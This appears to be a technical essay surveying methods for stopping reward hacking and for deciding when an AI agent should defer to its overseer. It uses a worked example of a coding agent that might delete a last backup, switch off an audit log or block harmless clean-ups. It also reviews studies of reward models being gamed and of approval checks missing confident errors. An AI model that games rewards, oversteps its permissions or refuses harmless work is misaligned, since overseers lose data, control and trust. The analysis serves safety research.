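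Some methods explicitly assume that errors come with signs of uncertainty. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, discounts rewards according to how much the members of an ensemble disagree and how much annotators disagree. The theory assumes that the expected size of the reward's error is at most some increasing function of these two disagreements. A confident error shared by all the predictors and annotators would violate that assumption. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds, but the annotators were simulated, so they could rate any action. Real annotators haven't rated a novel action, so there is no record of whether they would disagree about it.

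### A network that fails on unfamiliar inputs

A system can also measure familiarity directly, without relying on disagreement between predictors. *From Curiosity to Caution* adapts a technique that rewards exploring agents for reaching situations where a network makes bad predictions. It reverses the sign, so that bad predictions lower the score.

The researchers froze a reward model and took the list of numbers that one of its inner layers computes for each answer. They then trained a small second network to reproduce those numbers from the text. Its training data were answers that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, had written to questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. This step needed no human labels. The second network learns to reproduce the numbers for typical answers and makes larger errors on odd ones, so its squared error α serves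 as the uncertainty:

adjusted score = r̂ − λα.

r̂ is the reward model's score, and λ corresponds to k. In the test, the language model wrote up to 512 answers to each new question, and the program kept the one with the highest adjusted score. The table gives the percentage of kept answers that were correct, first at the best number of answers per question and then at 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
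|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly other subjects) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On familiar questions, the penalty prevented most of the decline. On the other two sets, the second network was itself working outside its training data. The reward model's scores had become so misleading there that using the penalty alone to choose the most ordinary answer worked better than combining the penalty with the scores.

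In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, carefully laid out and wrong, and it didn't end in the format the prompt asked for. The penalty moved it from first place to 996th. The penalty can't detect wrong arithmetic, but this answer also looked unusual. On another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first.

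In the original design, the second network learned to reproduce the reward model's own features, and the best setting reached 81.0% accuracy at 512 candidates. When it learned to reproduce the output of a random network instead, accuracy was at most 74.9%. A larger second network reproduced the features more exactly but gave slightly worse final results, because it also reproduced the features of unusual answers well.

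All the candidates came from one small language model, so "unusual" meant unusual for that model. If a coding agent proposes a type of action nobody has rated, that action is further from the predictor's data and should be easier to detect. On the other hand, typical answers to school mathematics problems are often correct, so preferring them was likely to help. Behaviour-supported policy optimization applies the same preference more strictly by giving unfamiliar tokens the lowest possible value.

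### When a model's errors look familiar

A novelty detector that uses a model's internal representation works only if novel inputs still look different from familiar ones in that representation. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that this condition can fail in world models, learned simulations that an agent uses to predict what will happen next. Their experiments involved predicting physical movement, not approval.

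The researchers trained a widely used type of world model on camera images from four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. An ensemble of five networks estimated the uncertainty of each predicted step. The researchers started the model from familiar and unfamiliar situations, ran it for 50 steps, and compared its predictions with what the same actions did in the real environment.

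When the simulation began from unfamiliar starting points, the five networks disagreed strongly at first, but their disagreement soon dropped to the level seen from familiar ones. The error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The simulation appeared to drift towards situations that were common in its training data, where all five networks agreed. The agent also tended to do well in those situations, so the predicted rewards were systematically too high. The evidence for the drift comes mostly from two-dimensional plots of the model's internal states, and Berger and colleagues describe the drift as an observation.

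An approval system could have the same problem if it uses such a simulation to predict an action's effects before rating them. If the simulation was trained only on deletions in which a second copy survived, it may predict a surviving copy even when there is none. The approval predictor would then confidently rate a familiar outcome that won't happen.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

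Ensemble members trained in the same way may all learn the same interpretation of the ratings. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) tried to keep every interpretation that fits. In its example, a designer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target. She prefers dirt paths to grass and never thinks of lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. After deployment, the robot encounters lava and may drive through it if it follows her reward function literally.

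Their robot treats the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants. A possible true reward is likely to the extent that her function leads to good behaviour by that standard in the places where she tested it. Write the true reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights w, and let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that her function produces in testing. Then

P(w | her function) ∝ P(w) · e^(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

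where β measures how good a designer she is, and Z(w) corrects for rewards that would make any behaviour look good. Since the test environment had no lava, every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there, and the robot learns nothing about that weight. It then samples many plausible w and chooses the path with the best worst case:

path = the path ξ that maximises min over w of w·φ(ξ).

Some sampled weights make lava terrible, so the robot goes around it.

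The method avoided lava reliably when the robot had a feature for each terrain. The researchers then removed the lava feature and gave the robot 50 raw sensor readings instead, and the results were similar. The method did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it labelled lava as one of those three, sometimes as a target. This removed some of the evidence of novelty before the robot started to reason about rewards.

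The same reasoning applies to the developer's backups. Her approvals fit both "old backups may be deleted" and "redundant data may be deleted". An agent that keeps both rules will approve deleting a spare copy, since both allow it, but will score deleting the last copy by the second, stricter rule. Five networks that had all learned the looser rule would all have approved deleting the last copy. The agent can apply the stricter rule only if that rule is among the candidates it has been given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method can't be expected to work unless the set of possible rewards includes a reasonable approximation of the true one, and they tested only rewards that are weighted sums of features.

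### What caution costs

Worst-case planning avoids everything unfamiliar, even what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". Rewards are only meaningful relative to something, so a worst case needs a reference point, and the choice of reference point affects how far this avoidance goes. If the designers give the starting position a reward of zero under every w, staying put is the only option with no uncertainty, and the robot tends to stay there when the alternatives are very uncertain. Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail by becoming inert in this way, but here the inertness results from the designers' choice of reference point.

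A gate can end up in the same position. Suppose scores can't exceed 1, the threshold is 0.80 and k is 1. The gate then blocks any action with an uncertainty above 0.20, even if the predictor gives it a perfect score. If the build cache is empty and only unfamiliar clean-ups remain, the gate blocks them and the disk stays full.

The problem also persists because an agent that never takes novel actions gets no ratings of them, so its uncertainty about them never falls. Asking the overseer about an uncertain action would break this loop, but it would take up her time.

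A penalty based only on uncertainty also doesn't account for how much harm an action could do. Uninstalling the phone simulator and deleting the last backup may be equally unfamiliar, but the developer can reinstall the simulator in ten minutes. If both actions have the same u, they lose the same number of points. Raising k enough to prevent the deletion also prevents the uninstall, unless the developer sets a different k for actions she can undo.

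In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that caution in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in the next. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, directly on comparisons based on AI feedback, at three levels of conservatism. A more conservative setting keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as a proxy reward. Their measure of hacking damage adds up the periods in which the proxy reward had grown by more than the true accuracy. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, from the least to the most conservative version.

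In the proposed mechanism, conservative training makes the model's answers less varied, the reward models disagree more about such answers, and further training then exploits the unreliable scores. The measurements support this only in part. Disagreement rose with conservatism, from 1.80 to 2.09, but the variety of the models' word choices was almost identical at all three levels of conservatism, and the most conservative model's answers were closest to the reward models' training data. The mathematical argument for the first step also fails, because the proof shows that variety can't fall as conservatism rises, the opposite of what the proposition states.

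The damage figures are doubtful too. The gap between proxy and true reward was negative for most of training, and it reached about −3 million for the least conservative model. The researchers divided each reward by its starting value, so this probably reflects a starting accuracy of zero. The most conservative model also had a stronger penalty for changing in the second stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage. With only three levels of conservatism, damage would rise in this order by chance one time in six.

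Even if the result holds up, it concerns a language model that stays close to its old behaviour, not an agent that marks down uncertain actions. The second stage of training maximised the mean score and did not penalise disagreement. The experiment is a reason to test whether a cautious starting point helps, but it provides little evidence about pessimistic scoring.

### Training an auditor on past overestimates

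Afrin and Shihab's proof implies that detecting an error the predictors share requires information from outside them. One source is a record of cases that the predictor scored highly but that turned out badly. Kong, Xu and colleagues trained a separate model on such cases in *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026).

Their system chooses examples for training a robot. For each starting situation, it has one existing sequence of movements and four alternatives. A world model generates a video of what each sequence would do, and a reward model scores the videos. The researchers also ran every sequence in a simulator to get its true score. They labelled a sequence overrated if its predicted score was at least 0.58, its true score was at most 0.42, and the gap between them was at least 0.20. The auditor learned to predict this label from the reward model's scores and uncertainty and from simple measures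 of video quality.

The auditor assigned the higher risk to the overrated sequence in 77% of pairs where only one was overrated. Of the fifth of cases it scored as riskiest, 22.6% were overrated, compared with 1.6% of the fifth it scored as least risky.

The researchers then compared ways of choosing replacements in 384 test situations. Choosing the sequence with the highest predicted score led to 310 replacements, of which 219 (70.6%) were worse than the original. The full system, which also required a clear predicted advantage and a low audit risk, made 111 replacements, of which 59 (53.2%) were worse. It also made fewer good replacements, 52 instead of 91, so the average quality of the chosen sequences was the same. When every method had to make 111 replacements, choosing by audit risk gave 53 bad ones, compared with 64 when choosing by predicted advantage.

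Kong and colleagues also compared the auditor with simpler signals of uncertainty. Robots trained on the auditor's choices succeeded at 76.3% of their tasks. With the same number of replacements, the success rate was 75.0% when the selection favoured low uncertainty in the reward model's predictions and 75.6% when it favoured consistent scores. With no replacements, it was 73.3%. These gains are small, but the auditor did best in all three training runs.

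An approval system could use the same design. The overseer would rate a sample of the actions that the predictor scored highly, and an auditor would learn what the false approvals have in common. Unlike disagreement between predictors, this could catch a mistake that every predictor makes with full confidence. But the auditor is also a learned predictor, so it has to extrapolate when a new kind of overestimate appears. Kong and colleagues leave open how much new feedback the auditor needs when the models or the candidate actions change.

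### Which novel actions lose points

None of these studies tested the methods on an agent's requests for approval, but the disk example suggests where each would help. Switching off the audit log is the easiest action to flag as novel. It differs from everything the developer has rated, and a language model represents that difference, so a Bayesian last layer or a second network should flag it. An ensemble might flag it too, or its members might all score it highly because it frees disk space.

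The two deletions that together destroy a backup are harder to detect. Each deletion closely resembles actions the overseer has approved, and a detector of unusual inputs may not flag the pair. Worst-case planning catches the problem if "another copy exists" is among its features. An auditor catches it if the overseer has already rejected something similar that the predictor had passed.

Clearing the build cache on the team's shared drive is even harder to recognise as novel, because the command is familiar. If the system's input doesn't mention that colleagues are using the folder, the action gets the same score and uncertainty as clearing the cache on her laptop, whichever method the developer chooses. The same is true of the dangerous tasks and safe twins that Wu, Chen and colleagues built.

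Harmless actions can also lose points. These detectors score a routine clean-up written in an unusual scripting language as more novel than the familiar command that deletes the last backup.

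## When should the agent ask the overseer?

Deferral means handing a decision to the overseer. It lets a system avoid blocking a harmless action just because it is unfamiliar. But her time is limited, so the agent needs a rule for when a question is worth asking.

### What a question is worth

Let p, b and L again stand for the probability that the overseer would accept an action, the benefit if she would and the loss if she wouldn't, with blocking worth 0. Let C be the cost of asking, including her time and the delay. Without asking, the agent should take the better of acting and blocking, which is worth

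max(pb − (1 − p)L, 0).

If it asks and she answers correctly, it acts only when she would accept, which is worth pb − C on average. Asking is therefore better when

min(pb, (1 − p)L) > C.

The left side is the expected loss that the overseer's answer would avoid. If the agent would otherwise act, this is the expected loss from false approvals, (1 − p)L. If it would otherwise block the action, this is the expected benefit lost to false refusals, pb.

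Suppose the agent with the full disk considers clearing the build cache and deleting an old backup. Each action has a predicted approval of 0.95 and would save the developer ten minutes. Answering a question would take her one minute. If clearing the cache is a mistake, it takes five minutes to rebuild, but wrongly deleting the backup destroys 500 hours of work.

| Average value in minutes | Clear the build cache | Delete the old backup |
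|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 9.25 | −1,490.5 |
| Block | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Best choice | Act | Ask |

The agent should clear the cache without asking if p is above 1 − C/L, which is 0.8. For the backup, this threshold is 0.99997. If p is below C/b, which is 0.1 for both actions, the agent should block the action without asking, because the overseer would rarely accept it.

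An answer can also be useful later, because it becomes a new rating. If one answer about the cache settled 20 similar decisions, it would avoid an expected loss of 20 × 0.25 = 5 minutes, so asking once would be worthwhile.

The rule works only if p is roughly right. For a novel action, p may be far off, so some researchers have looked for learning algorithms that can detect when their data determine the answer.

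### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that must either answer correctly or say "I don't know". The learner starts with a set of possible rules, one of which is true. In each round it receives an input, and if it says "I don't know", it observes the answer. It fails if even one prediction is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed bound. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the guarantee covers inputs unlike any the learner has met.

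In one of the paper's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses among three routes through a network of roads. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three features, with unknown weights. After one trip along the middle route, the agent knows that a road with features [1,1,1] costs 3 and one with [1,0,0] costs 1. By subtraction, a road with [0,1,1] must cost 2. No combination of the known roads gives [0,0,1], so the learner answers "I don't know" for a road with those features. An agent that assumed equal weights would estimate the three routes at 14, 13 and 14 and stay on the middle one forever, although the top route costs 12. If none of the developer's ratings involved security, a learner of the first kind would ask about the audit log for the same reason.

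When H is finite and the answers contain no noise, the learner can keep every rule that fits the data and ask when the remaining rules disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most |H| − 1 questions. For example, "old backups may be deleted" and "redundant data may be deleted" disagree about an old backup that is the last copy, so the learner asks, and the answer eliminates one of them. Noisy answers require more questions. Under the bound given by Li and colleagues, the learner may need up to 738 questions to estimate, to within 0.05 and with 95% confidence, how often the overseer approves one kind of action.

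The guarantee requires the true rule to be in H. If it isn't, the remaining rules may agree on a wrong answer, and the learner then gives that answer without asking.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that forbidding all mistakes can also force a learner to ask a very large number of questions. Suppose exactly one of a million possible commands is forbidden. A learner that may never be wrong has to ask about every new command until it finds the forbidden one, which could take 999,999 questions. A learner that may make one mistake doesn't need to ask any, because it can allow every command until that mistake shows it which one is forbidden.

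For any finite H, they give a method that follows the majority of the remaining rules when few disagree and asks when many do. With k mistakes allowed, it needs at most

(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1))

questions. For a million rules and two mistakes, that is 300. This is a good bargain for clearing caches, but when the agent deletes backups, one of the two permitted mistakes could destroy the only copy.

### Deferring to a mentor

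*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that combines deferral with worst-case planning. The agent assigns probabilities to many world models and keeps the most probable ones, adding them until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. Instead of acting on this plan, the agent can defer to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, who chooses the action. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate the reward the mentor would get. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own plan's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case reward is zero.

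"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. It also considers any event E that has never happened before and that a program with limited time and memory could recognise. If the agent's pessimism parameter β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause E, although the mentor might. Nobody has to describe E to the agent.

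The safety proof uses a model that matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can rule out this model before E occurs. If it is among the models the agent keeps, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers. The probability that the guarantee holds is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the agent's initial probability for the model with the disaster. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within one hundred-millionth of 1.

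In the disk example, E could be the loss of the only copy of a customer's data. The agent would leave the first such deletion to the developer. If she deleted such a copy, the theorem would no longer cover E, though it would still cover narrower events that hadn't happened, such as the loss of this year's accounts.

The theorems assume that the agent's set of models includes the true world and the mentor's true policy. The safety result covers only catastrophes that the mentor wouldn't cause. Cohen and Hutter can make the set of world models large enough to include almost anything computable, but the agent is then impossible to run in practice. The performance results also don't bound how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

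*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats the payoff of each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the overall chance is the product of the payoffs. A 99.9% chance per step leaves a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The agent doesn't use probabilities over world models. It never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

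The paper first shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. Its positive result assumes that the agent knows the set of possible mentor policies and that this set is simple enough to learn in the usual sense. Under these assumptions, the paper's algorithm has a total extra risk, compared with the mentor, that goes to zero over time, and so does its rate of questions.

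Both results assume that the mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. If x and x′ are two situations, taking in x the action the mentor would choose in x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

K × (distance between x and x′),

for some constant K. The commands "rm -rf build/" and "rm -rf build /" show how demanding this can be. If the representation places them close together, K has to be enormous, and the assumption says very little about any other pair of situations.

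### Agents that ask too late

Theorems about when to ask for help don't show whether real agents recognise when they need it. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026), Plaut argues that training data can't show an agent what to do in every new situation. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop has no evidence on whether breaking a vase is good, bad or irrelevant. He wants agents to notice such situations, ask for help and act cautiously until it arrives.

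In the agenda's first project, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this using the game CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. On the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. They let the agent ask for help from a second agent, which they had trained on the new levels as a stand-in for a human supervisor. Over 1,000 levels, they compared several rules for when to ask.

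Five of the rules had the agent ask when it was unsure which move to make. All five improved its results, but it mostly asked after reaching the wall, when it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin in its unfamiliar position. Rules based on a detector of unusual observations did better. Asking at random did about as well as the detector-based rules and clearly better than the five uncertainty rules, probably because it spread the questions over the whole level.

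To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. One received the raw image and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation and asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). The agent had apparently not learned to represent the coin, since running right was enough in training, so an uncertainty estimate based on that representation couldn't reveal that the coin had moved.

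Plaut reports a later comparison in which a simple rule, asking after working on a level for a while without finishing it, beat sophisticated detectors. This rule suits a game in which the main risk is wasting time, but it wouldn't prompt an agent to ask before a quick, harmful action such as deleting the last backup.

The agenda also includes two findings about language models. Before a model is trained to chat, the probabilities it gives to multiple-choice answers match how often those answers are right. After chat training they no longer match, although higher probabilities still tend to go with correct answers. A developer therefore can't simply compare such a probability with a threshold like 0.99997. The second finding is that language-model agents acted more safely when a short instruction told them that they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out bad consequences. On a scale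 from 0 to 3, safety rose by 0.4 and helpfulness fell by 0.03.

### Confident errors and compulsory questions

An agent that asks only when it is unsure will never ask about its confident errors. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.99999 that the overseer would approve deleting the last backup. The agent then calculates an expected loss of 0.3 minutes, less than the minute a question takes, so it deletes the backup without asking. A better rule for when to ask wouldn't help, because the error is in the predicted probability.

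Compulsory consultation, which Christiano suggests in his essay on Arbital, is meant for such errors. The developer could require it by giving a low rating to every irreversible deletion the agent makes without asking. The predictor then only has to recognise that an action is an irreversible deletion, which is much easier than predicting whether she would accept it. But this rule wouldn't cover switching off the audit log, which isn't a deletion, and a novel action may fit none of her categories.

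Random checks don't depend on recognising anything. If an error occurs once in 1,000 actions, the chance that n randomly chosen checks include at least one instance is

1 − 0.999^n,

which reaches 95% at n = 2,995. At a minute per check, that is 50 hours of the overseer's time. If she checks 1% of actions, the agent will carry out about 300,000 actions in the meantime and make the mistake about 300 times. The chance that a check stops the very first instance is only 1%. Random checks are therefore a way to discover errors that the agent can afford to repeat, and they offer little protection against a single disaster.

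The overseer needs fewer checks if she concentrates them where errors occur. Suppose irreversible actions make up 2% of the total and all of these errors occur among them. One irreversible action in 20 is then an error, and checking 59 of them gives the same 95% chance of including at least one error. She could also check every irreversible action, which would stop the first error if she judged it correctly.

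### Ratings before the agent acts

The overseer can also rate actions that nobody has taken yet. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method for this called ReQueST. It starts with a learned model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to generate imaginary sequences of behaviour, τ. Each question is the sequence that maximises

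J(τ) + λ ln P(τ),

where J measures how useful a rating would be, P measures how realistic the sequence is, and λ sets the balance between them. J takes four forms. It favours sequences on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, sequences with the highest predicted reward, sequences with the lowest, or sequences unlike any that the user has rated. The user labels each step good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward models train on the labels before the next round of questions.

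Asking about the sequences with the highest predicted reward can expose confident errors, because these sequences resemble what the agent would choose. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. The initial examples led up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model predicted even higher reward beyond it. The first questions chosen for high predicted reward were therefore about the far corner. After the user labelled these positions neutral, later questions of this kind moved to the goal itself.

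Reddy and colleagues then started the agent near the trap, far from where it had started in training. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, which collected ratings only on real behaviour in the training environment, identified none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. When the test conditions matched the training conditions, ReQueST did no better than these methods and sometimes did worse. The users in all these experiments were programs given the right answer.

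*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the learned simulation, and rating the simulated videos took another ten hours. Training involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, all of them caused by contractors' mistakes while exploring. The agent collected two apples on average. A standard agent collected all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge.

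A developer could use the same approach with a coding agent by rating the highest-scoring proposed clean-ups before the agent may run any of them. Because of the selection effect, these actions tend to be overrated, so rating them corrects the errors that most affect the agent's choice. In the worked example, an average of 2.3 of the 100 bad novel actions score above clearing the cache. If she repeatedly rates the top-scoring action and corrects its score, she needs about two corrections before clearing the cache scores highest. With 1,000 candidates, she needs about 23. These numbers assume that correcting one score leaves the others unchanged.

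With this method, the agent can't ask the overseer about situations that the learned simulation fails to generate. The method also works better when danger has visible warning signs. Rahtz and colleagues give the contrasting example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe state differs very little from one that leads to a broken cup.

### The person who answers

All these calculations have assumed that the overseer answers correctly. Suppose instead that she accepts every good action but refuses a bad one only with probability h. Asking is then worth

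pb − (1 − p)(1 − h)L − C.

For the old backup, this is positive only if h is above 99.4%. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, asking and following the answer would lose an average of 1,288 minutes, compared with none for blocking. Finding the one-in-1,000 error would also take about 22,000 random checks instead of 3,000. People pay less attention as prompts accumulate, so each needless question also makes the answer to the next important one less reliable.

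A question to the overseer, like the input to an approval model, has to contain the fact that determines the answer. Even a careful overseer may approve a deletion if the agent doesn't mention that no other copy exists. When the agent asks about imagined behaviour, the description can also be wrong or hard to understand. Reddy and colleagues found that unrealistic questions were useful on the simple map, but realistic ones worked best in a car-racing game.

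A mentor might also fail to see that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if we could trust the mentor not to carry it out, as Cohen and Hutter point out. This is a reason for the agent to ask "What would you do?" instead of "May I do this?", but the overseer then has to do part of the work.

Asking can also cause long delays. If the developer is asleep, the agent may have to wait eight hours for an answer that saves her ten minutes, and waiting could do harm if the full disk stops a database overnight. One person overseeing fifty agents would spend more than eight hours a day answering them if each asked ten one-minute questions. Plaut accepts that asking may become impractical when there are too many agents per supervisor, but he argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision.

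Amazon's commercial coding agent, Kiro, has an optional mode, launched in November, in which a language model approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and defers to the user when it can't decide (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro*). In an earlier one-week sample, 15.8% of Kiro's tool calls led to a permission prompt, and users said yes to 97.1% of these prompts. During a week of internal use of the new mode, permission rules handled about 70% of actions. The model reviewed the rest and referred about 2% of those to the user, or roughly six in every 1,000 actions overall.

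Giri and Raina don't report how many unsafe actions the model approved. The model refers an action to the user only when it detects its own uncertainty, so a confident mistake would go through. Users can guard against some of these mistakes by marking kinds of action as "always ask", which makes Kiro skip the model's review and prompt them directly.
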